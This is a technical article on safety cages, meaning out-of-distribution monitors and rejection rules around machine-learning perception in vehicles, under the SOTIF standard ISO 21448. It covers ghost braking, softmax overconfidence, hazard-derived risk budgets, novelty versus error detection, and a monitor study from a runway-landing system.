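# Safety cages for machine-learning perception under SOTIF (ISO/PAS 21448): handling input the model does not recognise

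## The SOTIF standard and the problem of unfamiliar input

A safety cage is a monitor and a set of rules that engineers put around a machine-learning model in a vehicle. The model turns data from cameras, radar or lidar into a description of the road, including pedestrians and lane edges. The monitor scores how much each input differs from the model's training data, and the rules determine what happens to the model's output when the score is high. The cage is meant to catch unfamiliar input, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) input, before the vehicle brakes or steers because of it.

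The engineering case for a cage usually starts from safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The term refers to both a property of a vehicle and the international standard for achieving it, ISO 21448. ISO (2022) defines the property as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where the function is not good enough for the situation even though nothing has broken.

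### Two ways to brake for nothing

Carmakers already had a safety standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, which was published in 2011 as the automotive adaptation of the general industrial standard IEC 61508. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that electronic hardware can compute incorrectly or fail completely, and that software developers make conceptual and implementation errors.

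An automatic emergency brake stops the car when its sensors report an obstacle and the driver does not react. If a memory fault in the brake's control unit corrupts a distance reading and the car brakes hard on an empty road, the case falls under ISO 26262, because a component no longer meets its specification.

Even when the hardware and software are free of such faults, the perception software may mistake a road sign beside a highway for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes just as hard. This is ISO's example of a SOTIF problem. Engineers call it ghost braking, meaning emergency braking when there is nothing to brake for. The drivers behind face the same danger in both cases, but the remedies differ because checking for faulty memory does not help the software recognise road signs.

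According to ISO, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses departures from it, so it has little to offer when the intended functionality is itself the problem. ISO concedes that a perception model that confuses signs with cars could also be read as having a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 covers. Deep learning strengthens ISO's argument. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the supplier Bosch point out that nobody can specify how pedestrians look, in all their variety, at the level of camera data. If the specification does not include such a description, a missed pedestrian does not violate it.

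### From insufficiency to hazard

A functional insufficiency can be in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or in the technology, such as a sensor with too short a range. Unfamiliar input often involves both. In the road sign example, the sign was missing from the specification and therefore also from the training images.

An insufficiency does no harm until something in the driving scene, which ISO calls a triggering condition, activates it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), also from Bosch, gives the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop and is new to the network. The sign is the triggering condition. The network's failure to recognise it is an "output insufficiency", an error of one component. The hazardous behaviour is that the car then drives on instead of stopping. But if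 the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also means stop, the error has no consequence on the road. A monitor that scores unfamiliarity checks only the start of this chain. An unfamiliar input does not always cause a wrong output, and even a wrong output may not create a hazard.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers specified the function, such as kinds of road, speeds, weather and time of day. Whether an input is inside the ODD and whether it is familiar to the model are separate questions, because people define an ODD in words such as "rain" and "urban road", while a network receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which appeared on streets that were already inside many ODDs. Many detection datasets did not contain them, and a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian. A check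 on location and weather would not have detected this problem.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by two properties, namely whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The goal of SOTIF is to evaluate and reduce the risk in Area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios), according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes this work as moving scenarios between areas. Finding a hazard moves the scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, and mitigating the hazard moves it to Area 1 (known harmless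 scenarios).

Unknown hazardous scenarios are difficult to address because nobody can list them or show that none remain. Willers and colleagues relate this to the long tail of driving: an enormous number of situations are each very rare, some are dangerous, and finding them by chance would take a practically impossible number of hours on the road. A safety cage is attractive because its developers do not have to specify the unfamiliar input in advance, provided the monitor detects it as unfamiliar.

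### The SOTIF loop

The standard arranges its activities as a loop with an exit condition. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes through the standard clause by clause and applies its quantitative part to ghost braking.

1. **Specification (Clause 5).** Engineers describe the function, the system design and its known limits.
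2. **Risk analysis (Clause 6).** They look for hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle. A behaviour drops out if each hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. Ghost braking stays in, because a car behind may hit the braking vehicle. The engineers then set an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk they will tolerate.
3. **Causes (Clause 7).** They search for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could produce the behaviour, and judge whether the design can be acceptable as it stands.
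4. **Functional modification (Clause 8).** If it cannot, they change it. They can alter the system, restrict the function, hand authority back to the driver or take measures against foreseeable misuse. The changed design goes back to Clause 5 and the analysis starts again. A safety cage enters the vehicle here, as an alteration of the system, and so it has to go through the same analysis for hazards of its own.
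5. **Verification of known scenarios (Clauses 9 and 10).** Once no further change seems necessary, the engineers plan the tests and run the scenarios they have identified, on single components and on the integrated system.
6. **Validation against unknown scenarios (Clause 11).** They estimate the risk from situations nobody thought of, for instance by long drives on public roads.

Clause 12 covers reviewing all this evidence and recommending for or against release, and Clause 13 covers monitoring vehicles in use.

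The standard's worked example shows how to set the driving distance for validation. It requires that the emergency brake not cause unintended braking more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The benchmark is the average distance between such collisions, *B* = *M* / *A*, where *M* is the distance all vehicles drive in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The example conservatively uses a high estimate of *M* and a low estimate of *A*, which increases the distance the system has to achieve.

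With invented round figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions a year, *B* is 3 million kilometres. The example assumes that ghost-braking events follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently at a constant average rate. If the true rate were one event per *B* kilometres, the chance of driving *d* kilometres without an event would be e^(−*d*/*B*), which falls to 5% when *d* is about 3*B*. A test fleet would therefore need to drive about 9 million kilometres without a ghost-braking event to support the claim at 95% confidence.

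That target is for a driver-assistance function whose errors a person can sometimes correct. Betschinske and colleagues note that for higher levels of automation, the same derivation gives test distances that are not feasible to drive. They reviewed known ways of reducing the effort and found that none can fully replace road testing.

Simulation can help with the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that writes scenario layouts, runs each in the Unity-3D simulator and flags it as an Area 3 scenario if the vehicle's navigation software violates a safety constraint at any point in the run. The framework searches a coarse grid of symbols rather than the space of rendered images. It can find a dangerous arrangement of obstacles or a blocked line of sight, but it is much less useful for testing whether a camera network can handle an object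 whose appearance is new to it.

### Scope, history and revision

The document began in January 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a precursor to a full standard that ISO issues when industry needs one urgently. According to Henriksson and colleagues, ISO must withdraw a PAS that does not become a full standard within six years. ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) lists its focus as emergency intervention systems and driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, on a scale from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the system drives everywhere without help. The specification could also be used at higher levels, though additional measures might be necessary.

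The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, replaced the specification in June 2022. It has 181 pages and covers levels 1 to 5 of driving automation. The committee reworked the definitions to make the hazard model clearer, changing "triggering events" to "triggering conditions", and added the clause on vehicles in use. Machine learning also became more prominent. The 2019 text mentions it in the introduction, while the 2022 text lists the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms separately in its table of hazard causes and assigns them to ISO 21448. A separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles more generally.

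Work on a second edition began on 14 October 2025, according to the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards body. A working draft reached the study stage on 3 July 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The draft keeps the 2022 scope statement. The 2022 text remains in force until the new edition appears, although much of the research on safety cages cites the 2019 specification.

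The standard excludes deliberate attacks, including cybersecurity threats, and refers attacks on vehicle vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes deliberate abuse of a feature but covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

The border between SOTIF and security is less clear for perception models. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a network misread a scene, and Willers and colleagues observe that an attacker can use one by changing the car's surroundings, without breaking into the car. Abrecht and colleagues give such a patch on a stop sign as an example of a triggering condition, although their paper otherwise keeps closely to the standard's terms. Under ISO's scope, a deliberate sticker belongs with security, while one that confuses the network by accident would be a SOTIF matter, but a monitor receives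 only the image in either case.

### Why a classifier has no output for "I do not know"

Most image classifiers end in a function called softmax. For an image *x*, the network computes one score *v* for each class it has learned, and softmax turns the scores into numbers that look like probabilities:

$$P(y=j \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_j(x)}}{\sum_i e^{v_i(x)}}$$

Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, and the scores are 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing 54.6 by 58.3 gives a confidence of about 0.94 for "pedestrian".

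Softmax uses only the class scores, so scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the highest-scoring class a probability of 0.94 whether the image shows a person, a fallen tree or static. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed classes, so all of the probability goes to pedestrians, cyclists and cars even if the object is none of them. Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give 0.94 too, so the calculation removes any sign that all three classes fit badly.

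Willers and colleagues report that networks with softmax outputs tend to be overconfident, and that those built from the common ReLU unit (a function that passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero) can produce arbitrarily high confidence on data far from anything in training. Doubling the scores from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.94 to 0.997, and in a ReLU network the scores can keep growing as the input moves further from the training data.

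Henriksson and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used one minus the highest softmax value as an anomaly score, so that low confidence counted as a sign of unfamiliarity, and then fed in images of random noise. With the network VGG16, a noise image scored higher than a genuine test photograph only about 33% of the time, which is worse than chance. With another network, DenseNet-121, it scored higher 99% of the time. Softmax confidence can therefore work almost perfectly as a warning on one network and fail completely on another, even though telling small photographs from random noise ought to be easier than detecting unfamiliar input on a road at dusk.

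One way to handle unfamiliar input is to add a class called "other" and train the network on examples of it. This helps with the examples available, but Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) argue in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* that training on all possible unknowns is infeasible. They connect the unknowns left out of training with SOTIF's unknown hazardous scenarios.

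Low confidence can also have two causes. The data may be noisy, as when motion blur smears a figure at the roadside and the pixels fit a pedestrian or a cyclist about equally well. Or the image may be sharp but unlike anything in the training set. Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper on Bayesian deep learning, which ISO lists in its bibliography, calls the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not help with a blurred frame, which a better camera or the next frame may fix.

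Softmax responds to this kind of noise. Scores of 2, 1.8 and 0 give a top confidence of only 0.51, which is reasonable for an object that could be either of two known things. But softmax has no such mechanism for the model's ignorance, so a monitor for unfamiliar input has to fill that gap.

### The safety cage

The term "safety cage" was in use before it was applied to neural networks, at least as early as 2011, when *Safe automotive software* (Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues) proposed a reference architecture with "adaptive software safety cages". The proposal was a response to ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions, which was about to appear, and was not aimed at unfamiliar images. Driver-assistance functions had come to depend on algorithms so complex that certifying them could be very difficult or even impossible. The architecture was meant to make formal verification (mathematical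 proof that software meets its specification) applicable, and to use data from several sensors to reduce the safety requirements on the vehicle control systems.

Swedish researchers gave the term "safety cage" the meaning used here in SMILE, a series of projects involving companies and research institutes. Henriksson and colleagues, whose affiliations include Volvo Cars, the engineering firm Semcon and the research institute RISE, describe the cage as a "reject option" for a classifier when the input does not resemble the training data, and they call the monitor a supervisor. SMIRK, an openly published emergency braking system for pedestrians, is a complete system of this type. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) uses the related term "dependability cage" for an approach from TU Clausthal in Germany.

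The two parts of the cage can fail independently. The monitor may give a strange image a low score, or the rules may mishandle a correct score, for example by discarding the detection of a real pedestrian because the image was unusual. A false rejection occurs when the cage rejects input that the model would have handled correctly, and a missed anomaly occurs when the cage accepts input it should have stopped. In an emergency braking system, a false rejection can keep the car from braking for a person, so a stricter cage is not necessarily safer.

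Henriksson and colleagues argue that driving in surroundings too different from the training data is a major hazard under SOTIF, and that the SOTIF process should therefore lead to a safety requirement for a supervisor. The steps in ISO 21448 could lead to that requirement, but whether they do for a given vehicle depends on its hazard analysis.

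## Deriving the requirement for a safety cage from the hazard analysis

The hazard analysis starts from what the function has to do for the driver, before any discussion of neural networks. For example, an emergency braking system might have to stop the car for pedestrians on city streets, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. At the vehicle level, its two possible failures are not braking for a person and braking when there is nobody to brake for.

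### Rating the hazards

Engineers rate each hazard for severity and controllability on scales from ISO 26262, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). For the example brake, an analyst might rate a missed pedestrian S3 and C3, because the function acts only when the driver has not. Ghost braking might be rated S2 and C2, because the driver behind can usually stop in time.

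Both hazards stay in the analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues say in one place that a hazard stays if its severity *and* controllability are above zero, and in another that it stays if its severity *or* controllability is above zero. The "and" version agrees with the account by Betschinske and colleagues.

ISO 26262 adds a third rating, for how often the vehicle is in the situation, and classes low combinations as "QM" (quality management), meaning it assigns them no safety integrity level. A hazard rated S1 and C1 is QM however often the situation occurs, but it still counts under SOTIF. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show the difference with a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, where the hazard is that the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable. Their ISO 26262 analysis gave QM because the driver remains responsible for the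 vehicle at level 2, while their SOTIF analysis of the same feature gave S2 and C2.

They then assumed, for the sake of the example, that the remaining risk was above the acceptance criterion, and added a requirement that the system use diverse sensing procedures to keep the feature inside its ODD. The analysis could equally have led to a requirement for a safety cage instead of redundant sensing, and the ratings give no basis for choosing between them.

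### What the model does with each triggering condition

The next step is to list the triggering conditions and find out how the model responds to each. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort the runtime threats to a perception model into kinds that are useful as a checklist:

- **Novelty.** The object belongs to none of the model's classes, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a model that has no class for dogs.
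- **Covariate shift.** The content is familiar but the image is degraded, for instance by fog, dusk or a faulty camera.
- **Semantic shift.** The object belongs to a known class but looks or behaves unusually. Their examples are an overturned truck, and people in winter clothes in front of a detector trained in summer.
- **Adversarial input.** Someone has altered the scene to fool the model. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards.
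- **Errors on familiar input.** The image resembles the training data and the model gets it wrong anyway.

For each condition, the engineers run examples through the model and trace how its output affects braking. If the detector labels the rider of an electric scooter a pedestrian, the car still brakes, so the error creates no requirement. If it overlooks a person in a heavy coat, the car may hit that person. If it labels a drifting plastic bag a pedestrian, the car brakes for no reason, which is called ghost braking. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and others showing that an obstacle detector's errors are dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. They suggest using the hazard analysis to find those regions and building monitors for them, and add that nobody had yet tried this for machine-learning monitors.

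The kind of threat also determines which remedies can work. A backup sensor or noise filter may compensate for fog in an image, but neither helps with a novel object such as an overturned truck. The model has no class for such an object, so analysing the image again will not produce the right one.

Turning a hazard into a requirement that software can check is harder for a camera-based perception model than for older machines. Ferreira and colleagues contrast this model with a factory robot that must not collide with people. Engineers can write that goal as a rule that compares the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle with the robot's braking distance. A road vehicle's emergency brake cannot stop for every obstacle the laser detects, because it may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. Engineers cannot write the rule in terms of pixel values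 either. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the requirement has to refer to the perception model's input, internal activations or output.

### Choosing among the modifications

When the risk is too high, the engineers have to change something, and a cage is only one candidate.

**A better sensor or more data** addresses the insufficiency itself. If the model overlooks winter coats, developers can add photographs of them to the training data without reducing availability. But this works only for conditions that somebody has identified. Abrecht and colleagues point out that developers can collect only a finite sample of a practically infinite world, so a gap between the data and the ODD always remains. A new sensor can help with a whole family of conditions, such as darkness, but a model that processes its data will also receive unfamiliar inputs.

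**A narrower ODD** is the easiest change to make. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach* discusses pedestrian brakes that frequently fail in the dark, and suggests that a carmaker could sell such a system as "Daytime PAEB" (pedestrian automatic emergency braking). That name would make the system's limits clear, but drivers would have no automatic braking for pedestrians in the dark, where the article reports that 76% of the 6,283 pedestrians killed on American roads in 2018 died. The article favors adding lidar instead. Both of its authors worked for the lidar maker Velodyne, and the only lidar test in their reference list is Velodyne's own.

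Engineers can also narrow the ODD by speed. The article allows 0.25 seconds to process five camera frames, 0.1 seconds for the brakes to respond and a gap of two metres once the car has stopped. At 50 km/h the car covers almost five metres in those 0.35 seconds, so the system must recognise a pedestrian at a range of about seven metres plus the braking distance. At twice the speed, the braking distance is about four times as long. If the system cannot recognise a pedestrian at the required range, engineers must lower the function's speed limit. No such restriction keeps out unfamiliar objects, however, because an ODD cannot usefully exclude "anything the model has not seen" in the way it can exclude night or motorways.

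**Handing control to the driver** requires a driver who is attentive and has time to act. Inattention counts as foreseeable misuse, so the analysis cannot assume the driver is attentive. Handover is nearly worthless for an emergency brake, which exists for the moments when the driver has not reacted. It makes more sense for a motorway assistant that can give the driver several seconds to respond. Even then, the system has to detect that perception is failing before it can request a handover, so it usually needs a monitor as well.

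A safety cage is the only one of these changes aimed at objects that nobody has listed. It can wrap an existing model without retraining, and a separate team can develop it. However, it will sometimes reject correct output, and it is useful only if the vehicle can respond safely to a rejection. A sensible order is therefore to address the known conditions with data and sensors, restrict the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude what the function cannot handle, and use the cage for the rest.

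### Whether SOTIF requires a monitor

Henriksson and colleagues base their call for a supervisor on the step in the 2019 specification where engineers identify and evaluate triggering events. They conclude that the function needs a restriction, that a supervisor should provide it, and that developers should be able to trace a safety requirement to the supervisor.

Henriksson and colleagues infer the requirement for a cage from the process and do not present it as the text of a clause. Abrecht and colleagues, working from the 2022 standard, call monitoring for unseen data "one possible mitigation". Neither the validation in Clause 11 nor the field monitoring in Clause 13 requires a cage. The manufacturer carries out field monitoring and could use accident reports for it, whereas a cage has to judge each input in the moving car. ISO 21448 appears to require an acceptable result and leave the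 means open, so a team that could show acceptable risk without a monitor would not need one. The strength of Henriksson and colleagues' case is that this is difficult to show for a deep network on public roads.

They also admit that supervisors for driving perception "are not yet sufficiently understood" and want more research before a function that includes one is validated.

### A risk budget

A requirement to "detect unfamiliar input" is too vague to test, but engineers can use the acceptance criterion to put a number on it. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, they may base the criterion on principles such as doing at least as well as the existing system, or reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, and then divide it into measurable targets for classes of scenario. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

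Suppose the car meets an unfamiliar object 0.001 times an hour, or once in 1,000 hours. The model mishandles 20% of these objects in a way that affects the brake, and in 10% of those cases neither the driver nor anyone else recovers the situation. Without a cage, the rate of harmful events is

$$0.001 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.00002 \text{ per hour,}$$

or one in 50,000 hours. If the acceptance criterion for this class of scenario is 0.000001 per hour, one in a million hours, the risk has to fall by a factor of 20. The cage may then miss at most 5% of the harmful cases, provided that every catch prevents the harm.

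That proviso is demanding. Let *c* be the share of harmful cases that the cage catches and *e* the share of catches that prevent harm. The remaining rate is

$$0.00002 \times (1 - c\,e),$$

so the product *c e* has to be at least 0.95. If the vehicle's response works in only 90% of catches, even a perfect monitor leaves 0.000002 harmful events an hour, twice the target. The engineers would then have to improve the response, and work on the monitor would be wasted.

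The 5% also applies to the objects that the model mishandles, a smaller group than all unfamiliar objects. If the model mishandles 20 of 100 unfamiliar objects, a monitor that flags 95 of the 100 can still fail the requirement. If the five it misses are all among the 20, it has missed 25% of the mishandled objects, and the rate is 0.000005 an hour, five times the target. This can easily happen, since an object's resemblance to a pedestrian may cause both the model to mishandle it and the monitor to miss it.

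False rejections need their own limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 0.0001 times an hour the model correctly detects an ordinary pedestrian when the brake is the last chance to avoid a collision, and that half of these cases end in harm if the brake stays off. A cage that suppresses a share *f* of correct detections then causes 0.00005 × *f* harmful events an hour. With a separate allowance of 0.000001 harmful events an hour, *f* can be at most 2%. If both kinds of error split a single allowance of the same size equally, the cage may miss at most 2.5% of the dangerous unfamiliar objects and suppress at most 1% of correct detections.

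The least certain input to the derivation is the rate at which cars meet objects that nobody has thought of. Engineers can measure how a model handles a set of strange objects, but they can only guess this rate until vehicles have driven a long way.

### Three different things to detect

The budget counts harmful errors, while the usual definition of a cage refers to unfamiliar input, and an engineer could also have it check the ODD. These targets overlap without coinciding. Suppose the developers of the example brake trained its model on summer photographs, including some of partly hidden people:

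| Scene | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a winter coat, detected | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person in summer clothes behind a parked car, missed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary pedestrian, detected, with the car at 70 km/h | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dog, labelled a pedestrian | Yes | No | No |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar input would reject the winter coat, which the model got right, and accept the scene with the parked car, which the model got wrong. A perfect ODD monitor would flag only the speed, which a single photograph does not show. A perfect error detector would flag the dog and the parked car, so it would come closest to what the risk budget requires.

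### Novelty against model error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that error is the right target. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer Ω(*x*):

$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A monitor should reject all input outside this set, and they call such input out-of-model-scope. They describe OOD detection as a proxy for that goal, based on the assumption that a model is reliable only on the kind of data it was trained on.

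One of their objections is that the proxy has no clear boundary. They brightened CIFAR-10 images step by step and tested them on a network that classified 93.7% of the originals correctly. At brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. An engineer can't tell from these figures at which factor the images stop belonging to the training distribution. It is easier to tell whether a prediction is correct, at least when the image has a label.

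They then tested how much the choice of target matters in practice. They paired each of three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN's house numbers) with nine sets of OOD images: three with new classes, three with brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios.

The first experiment tested a perfect OOD detector, which the researchers could simulate because they knew which set each image came from. Even on the sets with new classes, its median recall of the network's errors was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios more than 7% of the errors passed the monitor. On altered and attacked images, its recall was even lower, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

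The 0.93 depends heavily on the mix of images and is probably too high for road driving. In a test set of 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of new classes, the network would make 630 errors on the familiar images, at the 6.3% error rate of the brightness example, and would have to get every novel image wrong. A perfect novelty detector would catch 10,000 of these 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 novel images, it would catch 100 of 730, or about 14%. Cars meet familiar objects far more often than novel ones, so most of a perception model's errors may well be on familiar objects. Novel objects could still account for much of the serious harm, but an experiment on small photographs cannot show whether they do.

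In the second experiment, Guérin and colleagues ran six published monitors on all 54 scenarios and compared them in pairs. The results differed depending on whether the task was to find errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that records the range of the network's internal features on the training data and rejects anything outside it, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. A team that chose its monitor from OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for finding errors.

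Networks misclassify some of their own training images (127 of 50,000 for one network in the study), and a monitor fitted to all the training data learns to accept similar images. When the researchers fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box without the misclassified images, its mean recall rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, and its mean precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding.

Later results give the argument some support. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) fully adopts the error target. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that, of the tested methods, the plain softmax score was the best at finding misclassified images, though not at finding OOD images. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), none of the evaluated methods beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of causes of failure. This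 finding is awkward for monitor research in general because softmax can behave badly on input far from the training data.

Other work makes the gap between the targets look smaller. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) tested a range of OOD detectors on CIFAR-10. All of them were much worse at distinguishing OOD images from misclassified familiar images than from correctly classified ones. Their false alarms therefore tend to occur on misclassified images, where an alarm is useful. A real OOD detector may catch errors that the perfect one simulated by Guérin and colleagues would miss by construction.

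Novelty may be worth keeping as a target too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that monitors check whether new input is sufficiently similar to the training data, and prompt retraining and a revision of the safety case when it is not. For that purpose, a new kind of scooter is worth reporting even if the model handled it correctly. Another reason is that engineers can measure errors only on labelled data. A car on the road has no labels for its sensor data, so an error monitor has to infer errors from the same signals that a novelty detector uses. Guérin and colleagues accept this. They describe the two targets as ways of evaluating a monitor, not as different designs, and recommend including OOD images in tests of error detection.

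Since many perception errors do no harm, the hazard analysis suggests focusing the requirement on those that do. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) first fixes how large a perception error the vehicle's controller can tolerate, then uses an OOD detector to predict when the error will exceed that bound. For the example brake and the separate allowances in the invented budget, a similar requirement could be that the cage catches at least 95% of the unfamiliar objects that would otherwise make the brake act wrongly, and suppresses at most 2% of correct pedestrian detections. Testers should check both figures separately for new objects, bad weather and unusual clothing because, as Ferreira and colleagues note, a monitor may detect errors well under one threat and poorly under another.

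### Sorting monitors in a landing system

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026), an aviation study, sorts monitors into three types by what they examine and tries all three on one system. Operational design domain (ODD) monitors check the operating conditions against written rules. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors compare the input alone with the training data. Monitors that use the model's internal features or output are classed as out-of-model-scope, because an anomaly there could come from a strange image or from the model misreading an ordinary one. Under this scheme, most published "OOD detectors", including those based on softmax, are out-of-model-scope monitors.

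The terminology is not yet settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out-of-model-scope when the model's internal representation lacks the features the model relies on, whether or not the model's output is correct. It relates this definition to guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, which lists the input, the output and the model's representation of the situation as things to monitor.

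The task in Dario and colleagues' experiment is to find the runway in a camera image during landing. Their ODD is a cone of permitted positions and angles in front of the runway. When they checked the public training set against it, only 7,868 of 12,212 images, about 64%, lay inside. So a model trained on the full set would have found many images familiar that were outside its ODD. They removed those images, trained a small object detector, and built one simple monitor of each type:

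- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the cone.
- The OOD monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in the image, and rejects values that were extreme in training.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor draws boxes around the internal features of correct detections and rejects features outside them.

On 2,212 synthetic test images of other runways, the detector was wrong on 20.2%. The table gives shares of all test images:

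| Monitors in use | Wrong output accepted | Correct output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Each monitor alone removes about a fifth of the errors, and together they remove nearly half, so they mostly catch different errors. The out-of-model-scope monitor makes less than half as many false rejections as the others, as one would expect from Guérin and colleagues' argument. But the combination wrongly rejects 31.1% of all images, or 39% of those the detector had handled correctly.

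The ranking reversed on degraded images. With the mildest of three levels of random noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting practically every image. The out-of-model-scope monitor missed most of them. At the strongest noise level, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images. Dario and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on the detector, whose features the noise also disturbs. The OOD monitor also missed most errors under a medium level of frosted blur, where the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught errors on just 6.0%.

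They recommend running the monitors in series, first the ODD check, then the OOD check, and finally the out-of-model-scope monitor on images that pass both. They also judge that the monitors still wrongly reject too many images to be used in a safety-critical system.

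## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

The cage compares the monitor's anomaly score with a cut-off. Moving the cut-off to reduce false rejections increases missed anomalies, and vice versa. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs receive similar scores, as they apparently did for the runway monitors, no cut-off separates them well. A cage's quality therefore depends mostly on the score, which can only reflect information in the data the monitor receives.

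### Where a monitor can look

In the pedestrian brake example, a monitor can use the camera image, the internal features the network computes from it, the boxes and class labels the network outputs, or data from a lidar if the car has one.

The **raw image** is available before the network runs. According to Ferreira and colleagues, classical signal processing is good at finding sensor defects and changes in light or weather, and engineers have used it to find water droplets in driving images. It is poor at detecting new kinds of object, since a street with a kangaroo in it can have normal brightness and contrast. A learned monitor may pick up more of the content, but small objects have little effect on a score for the whole image. An object of 40 by 80 pixels fills about 0.15% of a 1920 by 1080 frame. Even if its pixels score 100 times as high as the rest, the average rises by only about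 15%, which a change in the weather could easily match.

A **crop around a detected object** solves the problem of size. SMIRK's monitor, an autoencoder, works on such crops, but there is no crop unless the detector has found something. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) distinguishes two dangerous outcomes for an unknown object: the detector gives it a known label or misses it. A crop monitor can help only with the mislabelled object, so in an emergency braking system it can prevent some ghost braking but can't recover a missed pedestrian.

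**Internal activations** are the numbers that the network computes between image and output. Two networks trained on the same images can learn different features, so an image may be easy for one and hard for the other. Activations can reflect this difference, which a monitor that uses only the image cannot detect. Choosing which layer to monitor is difficult. Early layers mostly carry raw visual detail, later ones carry interpretation, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidelines on which to use.

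Monitoring the **output** takes almost no computation, but three class scores can't preserve much of what was odd about an image. Most measures of unfamiliarity based on the output were also designed for classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, rather than for detectors, which have to label and locate several objects.

**Rules of physical plausibility** use knowledge about the world to check detections. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that flags objects flickering in and out of successive frames, and others that learn the usual size of a box at each position in the image. A pedestrian box as tall as a house is suspicious even if the network is confident. But such rules need expert effort for every new task, seem to cause more false alarms, and cannot detect a consistent error. If the detector labels a litter bin "pedestrian" in every frame, the monitors accept it because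 it does not flicker and its size is plausible.
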